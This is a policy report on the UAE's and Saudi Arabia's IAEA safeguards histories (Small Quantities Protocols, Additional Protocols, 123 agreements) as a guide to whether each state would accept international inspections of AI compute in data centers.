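# UAE and Saudi nuclear safeguards records as a guide to accepting AI compute inspections

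## Nuclear safeguards agreements and the inspection rights each one grants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, uses reports, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material from civilian programs to weapons. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted the strictest standard inspections before it built a reactor. Saudi Arabia kept an exemption from most inspections until the end of 2024 and still has not accepted the strictest ones. Both states are also building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) with American chips. Some AI governance proposals would send outside inspectors into such buildings to check the chips, or the computations run on them, against a declaration or rule. Are the two nuclear records a reliable guide to how each state would receive those inspectors?

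No treaty yet provides for AI compute inspections, so the evidence on whether states would accept them is indirect, and much of it depends on the legal details of nuclear safeguards agreements. A government that "accepts IAEA safeguards" may have agreed to admit inspectors to almost any building at a day's notice, or it may have signed a text that gives them no right to visit at all.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state without nuclear weapons to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and accept inspection of it. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms. A Small Quantities Protocol suspends much of the agreement for states with very little nuclear material. An Additional Protocol extends the agreement to places and activities beyond declared material.

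### The Small Quantities Protocol

The IAEA drew up the first Small Quantities Protocol in 1974 to spare itself and small states a good deal of paperwork. A state qualified on two conditions, which the UN's disarmament research institute sets out in UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025). It could have no nuclear material in a "facility", a term that covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants and separate stores. And its total holdings had to stay within the limits in paragraph 37 of the standard agreement:

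- 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium
- 10 metric tons of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment
- 20 metric tons of depleted uranium at or below 0.5%
- 20 metric tons of thorium

How much uranium counts toward the one-kilogram limit depends on its enrichment, the share that can readily sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the rule multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so five kilograms at 20% use up the whole allowance. Below 20%, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. At 4%, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, the allowance is 125 kilograms, while a large reactor core holds tens of tons.

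Under the 1974 text, a qualifying state sends no initial report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA cannot carry out inspections or check building designs. The state need not announce a new facility until six months before nuclear material goes in, when the building may be nearly complete. The exemption depends on the state's holdings being small, but the IAEA cannot check that they are.

In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors revised the small quantities protocol. The revised version requires an initial report on nuclear material, even if the state has none, and restores the IAEA's right to make ad hoc and special inspections. It lapses as soon as a state decides to build a nuclear facility. Both versions suspend routine inspections, which UNIDIR describes as the majority of IAEA inspections.

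The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so the IAEA had to write to each government and ask it to amend or rescind its protocol. Some, including Saudi Arabia, took many years to do so. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 86 states had the revised protocol in operation on June 30, 2025, and 13 still had the original. The IAEA now draws no safeguards conclusion for those 13, citing the missing reports and inspection rights and the time these governments have had to make the change.

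### The comprehensive safeguards agreement

If a state has no Small Quantities Protocol, its comprehensive safeguards agreement applies in full. The agreement aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, mainly through bookkeeping, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

The state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones in which operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. It sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Later reports cover each change in inventory and each physical stock-taking, again with 30-day deadlines. For every area the accounts yield one figure:

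*material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing physical inventory*

Suppose a storage facility starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20 and ships out 30. Its books show 90 kilograms. If a physical count finds 89.8, the 0.2 kilograms unaccounted for may be a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA therefore states the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

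Inspectors check the state's figures by examining records, making their own measurements and obtaining duplicate samples, and they use seals and cameras to keep track of material between visits. To decide where to put the seals and cameras, they need to know what a plant is for, its capacity and layout, and how material flows through it. The state must supply this design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility, and inspectors may visit to compare the building with the drawings.

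The agreement provides for three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check the initial report, later changes to it, and material crossing the border. Routine inspections compare the state's reports with its records, and the records with the material. Special inspections take place when the state reports a loss or the IAEA judges that it has inadequate information.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors on routine visits may see only the records and a set of strategic points, which the IAEA and the state agree on in advance for each facility. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. The IAEA may make some routine visits unannounced, chosen at random. Its standard text also caps routine inspection at 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor, so a country with four reactors would face no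 more than 200. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is at least 450 inspector-days a year.

The host government keeps some control over inspections. It can object to a proposed inspector, although the IAEA Board may consider repeated refusals, and it can have its own officials accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay the visit. The IAEA needs the state's agreement for a special inspection that goes beyond the usual locations. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to act, and it can report the state to the UN Security Council if the IAEA cannot rule out diversion of nuclear material. These steps put political pressure on the state but do not give inspectors physical access.

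The standard agreement also lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards, and so out of inspection, for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved and promise not to make explosives with it, but it need not disclose classified details of the military activity.

### The Additional Protocol

The larger weakness was that inspectors relied on governments to declare the sites to be inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a UN commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons program in Iraq. It had gone "virtually undetected" despite annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the research arm of the US Congress. In North Korea, inspectors knew where to look but could not get in. IAEA measurements did not match the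 plutonium production that the government had declared, and in 1993 the government refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model text for a voluntary Additional Protocol. A state with a comprehensive agreement can decline the protocol, but if it accepts, the foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires its protocol to contain all of the model's measures.

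The first of these is a much longer declaration, which covers the state's whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research that involves no nuclear material, as well as waste and trade in listed equipment. A workshop that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, may never hold any uranium, so routine inspectors would have no reason to enter it. Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) gives such workshops as an example of the sites that the protocol opens to inspectors.

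Environmental sampling lets inspectors check what a state has told them. They swipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, which looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing change the isotopes in those particles and leave traces that are hard to clean away, so a few samples can show that a building once housed undeclared work.

These visits are called complementary access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, their two main purposes are to give assurance that a place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity and to resolve questions about whether a declaration is correct and complete. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the minimum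 is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances.

In principle the IAEA may name any location in the country for complementary access, but in practice this right has limits. Outside the declared sites and activities, inspectors come to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them another way, for instance at a neighboring location. The IAEA also may not use complementary access to check the longer declaration mechanically, item by item.

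#### Managed access

Opening more buildings to inspectors exposes more of a government's secrets, so the protocol provides for managed access, which lets inspectors make their checks while unrelated secrets stay hidden. A state may request managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. The state may cover a piece of equipment or keep inspectors to an agreed route, but it may not use managed access to stop the IAEA from establishing whether undeclared nuclear work is going on at the site.

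Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the government can send an advance team to a company before the IAEA arrives, to help the company's staff identify export-controlled technology or national security information on the premises. US preparation for inspections is only a partial guide to what a Gulf state would do, because the United States has nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on special terms.

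The IAEA's 1972 safeguards text lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them but not take them away. It also lets a state draw a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process, so that inspectors measure the nuclear material entering and leaving without watching the step itself. Data centers pose a similar confidentiality problem because they hold customers' data and valuable AI models.

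#### How many states have accepted it

The UAE has had an Additional Protocol in force since December 2010, but Saudi Arabia has not signed one. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, showed 143 states with a protocol in force on December 31, 2024. The total on June 30, 2025 was 144, out of 191 states with any safeguards agreement. Guinea and Somalia have since joined, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which brings the count to 146. Some accounts still give a figure of 127, which is about a decade old and fits the list's entry-into-force dates up to the end of 2015.

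Saudi Arabia is therefore in a minority of roughly one state in four. The total is a weaker guide to how many governments tolerate intrusive inspection, because it includes Andorra, the Holy See and Palau, which have no nuclear industry to inspect. Acceptance by a state with reactors is better evidence of that tolerance.

A state that applies an Additional Protocol only provisionally can stop doing so. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

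### The broader conclusion

Each year the IAEA reports its findings on each country. If a country has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA usually concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If an Additional Protocol is also in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, once it has looked for undeclared material and activities and found no sign of them.

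Signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol does not automatically earn a state the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. In June 2026, the European Union said that 75 states had the conclusion and that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force. A state can also lack the conclusion without having acted in bad faith. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

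A state with the broader conclusion gets an inspection plan fitted to its circumstances. IAEA analysts map the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, and as long term if it would take five or more. Shorter routes, and those that use more sensitive material, get more inspection, so a state that accepts the most intrusive agreement does not necessarily receive the most inspectors. The IAEA had applied the current version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

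### 123 agreements and the gold standard

Supplier countries add their own conditions to those in IAEA agreements. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a country to have a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement, before it can receive significant American nuclear exports. The administration assesses each agreement against nine nonproliferation criteria and sends it to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to consider it. An agreement that meets the criteria takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. If the partner has no Additional Protocol, the 2020 defense authorization act also requires the president to send Congress a special report 90 days before the assessment.

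The strictest version is nicknamed the "gold standard". The partner adopts the Additional Protocol and gives up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two technologies that can produce material for a bomb. The UAE accepted these terms. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* uses the same phrase for a comprehensive safeguards agreement plus an Additional Protocol, with no promise about enrichment.

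The American gold standard combines a limit on what a country may build with a requirement to admit inspectors, and the difference between the two matters when interpreting either state's record. A government that rejects the package may object mainly to the limit, while one that accepts it may be doing so to get reactors and fuel, and might not offer the same access without them.

### The levels compared

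| Level | What the state declares | Where inspectors may go | Notice | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Quantities Protocol, 1974 text | No initial report; most other reporting suspended | Nowhere, while the protocol operates | None applies | Nothing |
| Small Quantities Protocol, 2005 text | An initial report on all nuclear material, even if zero; any decision to build a facility | Locations of reported material, for ad hoc inspections; other places by special inspection, with the state's agreement | A week to check the initial report; 24 hours for material crossing the border; consultation first for special inspections | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
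| Comprehensive safeguards agreement in full | All nuclear material, changes in inventory, and facility designs | Agreed strategic points and records, for routine inspections; ad hoc and special inspections as above | 24 hours or a week for routine inspections, depending on the material; some visits unannounced | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement plus Additional Protocol | All of that, plus fuel-cycle research, related manufacturing, waste and trade in listed equipment | Also any building on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and any place the IAEA names for environmental sampling, subject to managed access | 24 hours; two hours or less during a visit to the same site | All material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion), once the IAEA completes its evaluation |

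## The UAE's nuclear safeguards record

Like Saudi Arabia, the UAE started with an exemption from most nuclear inspections. In 1995 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It signed its comprehensive safeguards agreement on December 15, 2002, and the agreement took effect on October 9, 2003, according to the IAEA's list of its treaties with the country. An accompanying Small Quantities Protocol suspended most of the agreement's terms.

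That exemption lasted well into construction of the country's first nuclear plant. According to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), the protocol became non-operational on February 16, 2017, and its rescission took effect on September 6, 2021. The UAE almost certainly held the lenient 1974 version, because it signed before the 2005 revision existed. A revised protocol would also have lapsed as soon as the government decided to build a reactor, which it had done by the end of 2009.

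The UAE and Saudi Arabia used the same exemption. The UAE's ended nearly eight years earlier, and during its last six years the Additional Protocol gave inspectors another means of access.

### From the 2008 policy to the first reactor

In April 2008 the Emirati government published a policy paper on whether and how to develop nuclear energy. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists the policy paper's commitments, starting with "complete operational transparency" and the highest standards of non-proliferation, safety and security. The government also promised to work directly with the IAEA and to choose partners from "responsible nations". It renounced uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing in the UAE and planned to buy fuel abroad under long-term contracts.

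The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a right to enter buildings, which a promise of transparency does not. In February 2009, the UAE asked the IAEA's Board of Governors to approve one, and the Board agreed in March. UAE Embassy's *UAE and IAEA sign Additional Protocol to Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes the signing in Vienna on April 8, when the country was still evaluating "a potential civil nuclear energy program". The protocol entered into force on December 20, 2010.

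The Additional Protocol made up for much of the oversight lost under the small quantities exemption. Inspectors could now request complementary access, the short-notice visits described in the previous section. The UAE also had to declare its general nuclear plans for the next ten years. Under the 1974 exemption alone, it could have waited until six months before nuclear material arrived to tell the IAEA about a new reactor.

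The UAE signed its 123 agreement with the United States in the same year as the Additional Protocol. Under the 30-year agreement's "gold standard" terms, the UAE accepted international monitoring and gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which it also banned in domestic law.

In late 2009 the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation chose the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast of western Abu Dhabi. *Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) Experiences with Hybrid Export/Import Inspection Techniques* (Al Zaabi, AlHashmi and colleagues, 2021) gives the dates that followed. Construction of the first unit began in 2012, and the other three followed at yearly intervals. FANR, the national regulator, licensed the first unit to operate in February 2020, and it entered commercial service in April 2021. All four units now supply about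 a quarter of the country's electricity.

| Period | Agreements in operation | What inspectors could do | Stage of the nuclear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 to December 2010 | Comprehensive safeguards agreement, mostly suspended by the Small Quantities Protocol | No inspections | Policy paper, 123 agreement, choice of KEPCO |
| December 2010 to February 2017 | The same, plus the Additional Protocol | Complementary access, but no routine inspections | Construction of all four Barakah units under way |
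| Since February 2017 | Comprehensive safeguards agreement in full, plus the Additional Protocol | Routine, ad hoc and special inspections, and complementary access | Units completed, fueled and operating |

The UAE legally committed to the strictest inspections before it built a reactor, as is usually said. The Additional Protocol was in force more than a year before construction began. Routine inspections became possible only in 2017, when the first unit was nearly complete but had no fuel in its core.

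In *The Evolution and Future of the UAE's Safeguards Systems* (2023), Alhashimi, Brion and Al Shehhi, three officials of the regulator, say the exemption gave them time to recruit staff, write regulations and test their accounting systems. They also ran workshops for companies that held nuclear material and hosted an IAEA advisory mission. They first kept the national accounts of nuclear material on paper forms and in Excel spreadsheets.

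Saudi Arabia could have described its own exemption in similar terms. The Emirati case differs because the government had already committed itself to the stricter regime, so the preparation had a fixed end. The IAEA was also involved well before it had a right to routine visits. *Safeguards Licencing at Nuclear Facilities in the UAE*, a presentation published by the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network, credits early planning with the IAEA for allowing seals and surveillance equipment to be installed at Barakah with little disruption to the plant.

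### Inspection in practice

Few accounts of IAEA visits to the UAE have been published. The best-documented visit came in 2017, just after the exemption ended, when the regulator sent the IAEA its initial inventory of all nuclear material in the country. World Nuclear News' *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory* (2017) reported in May that inspectors then went to Barakah and to other places that used small amounts of nuclear material. At a later meeting in Vienna, the IAEA confirmed to the regulator that the inventory was complete.

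Short-notice visits need preparation by more than one agency. *UAE Safeguards* (Qassim, Al Suwaidi and colleagues, 2018), also from the regulator, calls advance arrangements with other national authorities "essential" to avoiding delays. Without them, a government that has signed an Additional Protocol could keep inspectors waiting while officials settle who can authorize access.

The UAE also reports all its imports of listed nuclear equipment to the IAEA without being asked, according to Al Zaabi and colleagues, who work in the regulator's safeguards department. The protocol requires a state to report its exports of such equipment every quarter, but to confirm imports only when the IAEA asks. The extra reporting was substantial because the UAE imported an entire power plant.

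#### The national regulator's inspections

The regulator carries out many more inspections than the public record shows for the IAEA, and reports of Emirati "safeguards inspections" usually refer to the regulator's. Its director general, Christer Viktorsson, told journalists in early 2026 that it had made 48 safeguards-related inspections and 98 import and export control inspections in 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. Mayyeri adds in *UAE Confirms Full Compliance With IAEA Nuclear Non-Proliferation Requirements* that the regulator spent almost 1,300 person-days on 36 inspections at Barakah. Those 36 covered safety, security and radiation protection as well as non-proliferation, so they should not be added to the other figures.

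All of these are visits by Emirati officials to companies they license. The visits show that the UAE has a working inspectorate, but they are little evidence of the country's tolerance for foreign inspectors.

Most of the 48 safeguards inspections probably took place away from the power plant. Alhashimi, Brion and Al Shehhi reported in 2023 that the regulator carried out about one safeguards inspection of its own at Barakah each quarter, in addition to supporting IAEA visits. They counted roughly 80 other organizations that held nuclear material, out of about 4,000 licensees of all kinds. The regulator chooses which of these organizations to visit based on the amount and type of material, the number of transactions, past compliance and staff turnover. It considers turnover because high turnover tends to precede poor record-keeping.

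Import and export inspections at Barakah also follow a quarterly cycle. Before the pandemic, a team spent about three days on site each quarter. It compared the plant's quarterly report with earlier notifications and shipping documents, then checked the equipment in the storage areas and reactor units against packing lists. The plant's owner and operator corrected any errors in their documents, and the regulator then used the results in its declaration to the IAEA. Counting AI chips would be more like checking delivered hardware against paperwork than like measuring uranium, and Emirati officials have done such checks for years at a sensitive site.

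During the pandemic the regulator moved part of this work online. A resident inspector at Barakah checked the equipment in person, while colleagues elsewhere examined documents over a video link and picked technology files at random for the operator to display. Al Zaabi and colleagues judged the method effective and suggested keeping it for some inspections. It relied on the regulator already having an inspector at the site, and a foreign inspectorate might not be able to station one there.

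On May 17, 2026, a wartime drone strike damaged an electrical installation at Barakah and forced the plant to use backup diesel generators, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors (IAEA, 2026). Grossi toured the plant around the start of June, according to Aletihad's *Director General of IAEA commends UAE Peaceful Nuclear Energy Programme* (2026). This was an official visit, not an inspection, but the government let the head of the inspectorate into a site that had recently been attacked.

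### The years of the broader conclusion

The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion, its most favorable finding, for the UAE in its assessment of 2022. Of the 74 states with the finding that year, only the UAE and Paraguay were new. The UAE's Additional Protocol had been in force for about twelve years by then.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) lists the UAE among the states that received the finding. For 2024 the IAEA reported 75 such states, one more than the year before, and named only Morocco as new. The UAE must therefore have kept the finding, unless another state regained it in the same year that the UAE lost it. Emirati state media also reported a renewal for 2024.

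Emirati reports appear to disagree about when the country achieved the finding "for the third consecutive year". In June 2025, Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA's Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025) tied the phrase to the IAEA's report on 2024. At the briefing in early 2026, Viktorsson reportedly said that the UAE achieved the status in 2025 for the third consecutive year. The accounts are consistent if he meant the year the IAEA announced the result. The IAEA usually publishes its findings around June of the following year, so a conclusion about 2025 was not yet public when he spoke and would have been the fourth in a row.

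The UAE's conclusion is confirmed for 2022 and 2023 and very nearly certain for 2024. In June 2026 the European Union again put the number of states with the conclusion at 75. That total gives no sign that the UAE has lost the conclusion, but it does not identify the states.

Some Emirati coverage also understates the result. Both Aletihad and Al Hammadi, in *UAE receives IAEA's highest recognition for nuclear safeguards*, describe it as an assurance about all *declared* nuclear material, which is the IAEA's weaker finding.

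Once the IAEA finds that a country has no hidden program, it can combine its measures under the two agreements and inspect declared sites less often, an arrangement known as integrated safeguards. The UAE was not among the 70 states under integrated safeguards in 2023, but Al Hammadi wrote that the IAEA had introduced them there by the time of the report on 2024.

### Why the UAE accepted inspections early

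At the signing in 2009, the Emirati ambassador to the IAEA, Hamad Al Kaabi, presented the Additional Protocol as proof of his country's commitment to transparency. The government also had practical reasons to accept the protocol, though these overlap and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation is that the UAE needed foreign suppliers. It had no reactor industry and had decided not to make its own fuel, so it had to import everything. Alhashimi, Brion and Al Shehhi describe the program as "heavily dependent" on imports and count ten nuclear cooperation agreements with other governments. Some suppliers cited the safeguards record in their agreements. The preamble to the UK's agreement, for example, cites the safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol and the 2008 policy paper. In *The UAE is a successful non-proliferation model for nuclear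 newcomers* (2025), Nour Eid, an independent researcher on nuclear programs in the Middle East, argues that the promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing helped make the contract with KEPCO possible.

Although the UAE bought its reactors from a Korean company, KEPCO, it still had reason to satisfy the US government. This was because KEPCO had developed its reactor from a design that US regulators had certified, and Westinghouse, the American company that owned the design, took part in the project.

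Supplier rules alone do not explain how much the UAE conceded. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, made the Additional Protocol a condition of supply only in 2011, and only for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The UAE had signed its protocol two years earlier and did not want to buy either technology.

Approval by the US Congress may explain some of the difference. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists the nine criteria that US law sets for a 123 agreement. They include safeguards on all the partner's nuclear activities and US consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement, but not an Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment. Argentina and Brazil obtained 123 agreements without the protocol after the IAEA adopted its model text.

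The UAE offered more than the law required. Since Congress has to vote to stop such an agreement, a partner mainly needs to avoid provoking a majority against it. Members of both parties in Congress have long supported the Additional Protocol, so generous terms were a sensible way to avoid a fight. This explanation fits the incentives well, but it is based on how Congress works, not on any Emirati account of the decision. The 2020 law that added a special report for partners without the protocol came too late to influence the UAE's decision.

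Reputation is also a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is thinner. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it moved equipment through companies in Dubai until it was exposed in 2004. Four years later, the UAE was asking the world to trust it with reactors. Eid notes that traders had used Dubai's free zones to transfer sensitive materials without authorization, and she finds that enforcement of export controls is still uneven across the emirates. This history suggests that the government had a reputation to repair, but it does not prove that the UAE signed for that reason.

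Eid also told the German broadcaster DW that the UAE sought nuclear power mainly for the status of being first among Arab countries, and less for any military purpose. The UAE published the findings of an IAEA review of its nuclear infrastructure, which few other states in the region have done. At an NPT meeting in May 2025, the UAE Mission to the UN (2025) called the Additional Protocol, which the UAE has already adopted, "indispensable" and urged every state without one to adopt it promptly. After taking that position in public, the government would find it embarrassing to abandon the protocol.

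Security ties with the United States may have mattered as well. American customs officers are permanently stationed at Dubai's ports, where they work with local officials to screen containers bound for the United States. The UAE has also taken part in American programs to detect nuclear material in cargo and to improve its export controls. This cooperation shows that the two countries were close partners and that the UAE was willing to host foreign inspectors as part of that partnership, but not that it accepted IAEA inspections in return for protection. Eid lists stronger ties with the United States among the benefits of Emirati transparency, but they were not necessarily the reason for it.

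The last explanation is that the UAE had almost nothing to expose. In 2009 it had no reactor, enrichment plant or spent fuel. Its Small Quantities Protocol is evidence of this, since only states with very little nuclear material qualified. The Barakah plant, built later, was a foreign design bought from a foreign company, so inspectors there would learn few Emirati secrets.

A small nuclear program makes inspections easier to accept, but doesn't guarantee that a government will accept them. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both had little nuclear material, yet Saudi Arabia declined the Additional Protocol. The UAE had a reason to accept it because it wanted to import reactors and gain American approval, and it has kept to the protocol even after acquiring four reactors.

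Part of this reasoning carries over to AI. The UAE again depends on imported technology, and it has already made commitments to Washington to buy American AI chips. But it accepted nuclear inspectors before it had anything for them to inspect, whereas it is now filling its data centers with chips and customers' data with no inspection agreement in place.

### The equal-terms clause

The UAE gave up enrichment conditionally. According to a July 2026 CNN story carried by KQ2, the UAE can seek to renegotiate its 123 agreement if the United States gives better terms to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. The United States would have to agree to any amendment.

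The US-Saudi nuclear agreement, announced on July 22, 2026, leaves open a path to enrichment and does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives the UAE obvious grounds to ask for the same terms. But any Saudi enrichment would need written agreement by both governments after a two-year joint study. The UAE may therefore prefer to wait to see what Saudi Arabia receives before asking.

No public sign of an Emirati request for looser terms appeared in the weeks after the announcement. That July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raised the possibility only as a question. On September 8, AIPAC's *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) mentioned only the UAE's right to make such a request. AIPAC, an American pro-Israel lobby group, opposes the Saudi terms and had strong reason to publicize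 a request. Neither source rules out a private one.

After the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to continue enriching uranium, members of Congress asked the Obama administration whether any partner wanted to change its 123 agreement. At a House hearing that September, a legislator asked Frank Klotz, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whether the UAE had sought release from its enrichment ban. Klotz said he knew of no such request, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Whatever Emirati officials may have said in private, the ban stayed in place.

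The UAE's 123 agreement with the United States bans enrichment, but the UAE made sure it could reopen the agreement if a neighbor got better terms. A successful request to do so in 2026 or later could loosen the ban without reducing inspectors' access, because the UAE's Additional Protocol is a separate agreement with the IAEA, which an amendment to the 123 agreement would not end.

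## Saudi Arabia's nuclear safeguards record to the end of 2024

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988, seven years before the UAE. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the Saudi government did not sign one until June 16, 2005. It attached a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most reporting and all inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), that exemption ended in 2024, more than 36 years after Saudi Arabia joined the treaty.

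### The exemption of 2005

By the time the Saudi request reached the IAEA's Board of Governors, the agency had turned against the protocol. Two days before Saudi Arabia signed, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, called the protocol a weakness of the safeguards system. The Board endorsed that view the same month, according to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*.

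The United States, the European Union and Australia pressed Riyadh to give up the protocol or accept inspections anyway. Dawn's *US pressing Saudis to accept full N-inspection* describes a proposed compromise in which Saudi Arabia would sign the protocol but promise to admit inspectors if the IAEA asked. The EU made a formal approach in Riyadh on June 12. Dawn reported that an EU diplomat had told AFP the EU requested a "gesture of good faith".

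The Saudi government refused, and its deputy foreign minister told EU officials that it would give the IAEA additional information "only if all other parties" to the protocol did the same. The quotation is from a confidential EU memo that the Associated Press obtained and reported in *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections*, published by Fox News.

The Board approved the agreement because it had no grounds to refuse. Saudi Arabia met the conditions, and 75 other states already had the same exemption. The Associated Press reported little concern that the Saudis were trying to build a weapon, but said diplomats found their resistance to inspection disconcerting. In Arab News' *Nuclear Pact Was Signed at Riyadh's Initiative* (2005), however, the Saudi ambassador in Vienna, Omar Kurdi, said that no governor had demanded wider inspections during the meeting. Diplomats at the meeting told the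 Associated Press that the Saudis had repeated their conditions during the debate, so the subject had evidently come up.

Saudi Arabia received the lenient 1974 version of the small quantities protocol, which is printed in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). The government still had to report its imports and exports of nuclear material, but could do so in one annual report.

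Later in 2005 the Board chose to revise the protocols and adopted the stricter text. ElBaradei had also offered it the option of abolishing them. According to UNIDIR, the IAEA preferred abolition because it would have put all states with comprehensive agreements on the same footing.

Saudi Arabia signed its agreement a few months before the stricter text was introduced, but the agreement did not enter into force until January 13, 2009, when the IAEA received written notice that the Saudi government had completed its domestic procedures. By then the stricter text had existed for more than three years, and the IAEA had been asking other governments to adopt it. Riyadh could have requested it too, but brought the old text into force instead.

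### The years of IAEA requests

For most of the next fifteen years, the IAEA tried to persuade Saudi Arabia to amend or rescind the protocol. The Arms Control Association (2026) refers to "repeated requests" and says the government was slow to respond.

Saudi Arabia's delay was unusual because the country was planning a large nuclear industry. In 2017 it approved a national plan for power reactors, and in 2019 its energy minister said that it wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment. The delay itself was not unusual. According to the IAEA, fifteen states still had the 1974 text at the end of 2024, and neighboring Oman amended its protocol only that year.

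The exemption mattered most when questions arose about particular sites. In 2020, newspapers reported that China had helped Saudi Arabia build a plant to extract uranium from ore, and that there might be another undeclared nuclear site. The Saudi government denied the first report and declined to comment on the second. Under the exemption, the IAEA could not inspect either site.

Even the full agreement might not have given inspectors access to the ore plant. The Congressional Research Service says Saudi Arabia would have had to declare such a plant, but the agreement excludes material in mining and ore processing from safeguards. An Additional Protocol would have required Saudi Arabia to declare any uranium mines and ore plants, and allowed inspectors to request access to the other site. The Arms Control Association, a critic of Saudi policy, finds no evidence that the country has violated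 the NPT.

### The research reactor in Riyadh

In November 2018 Saudi Arabia announced that it had begun building its first nuclear reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American research institute, reported that the reactor would have a power of 100 kilowatts and was planned to be ready by the end of 2019. INVAP, an Argentine state-backed company, built it at a government science campus in Riyadh. Reactors of this type are generally used to train technicians. Each of the two large power reactors Saudi Arabia plans would produce at least 14,000 times as much power.

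The safeguards agreement counts every reactor as a facility, whatever its size, so loading fuel would end the exemption. The 2005 text would have ended it no later than November 2018, when construction began. By keeping the old version, Saudi Arabia gained at least six years without routine inspections. It also delayed the IAEA's right to check the reactor against its design during construction.

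Argentina also had some leverage over Saudi Arabia. In The News International's *IAEA asks Saudi Arabia for safeguards on first nuclear reactor*, Robert Kelley, a former director of nuclear inspections at the IAEA, said Argentina would not supply the fuel unless Saudi Arabia accepted the international rules. He accused the kingdom of "dragging its feet for 30 years" over meaningful agreements. If Kelley was right, Saudi Arabia could not have used the reactor without ending its exemption.

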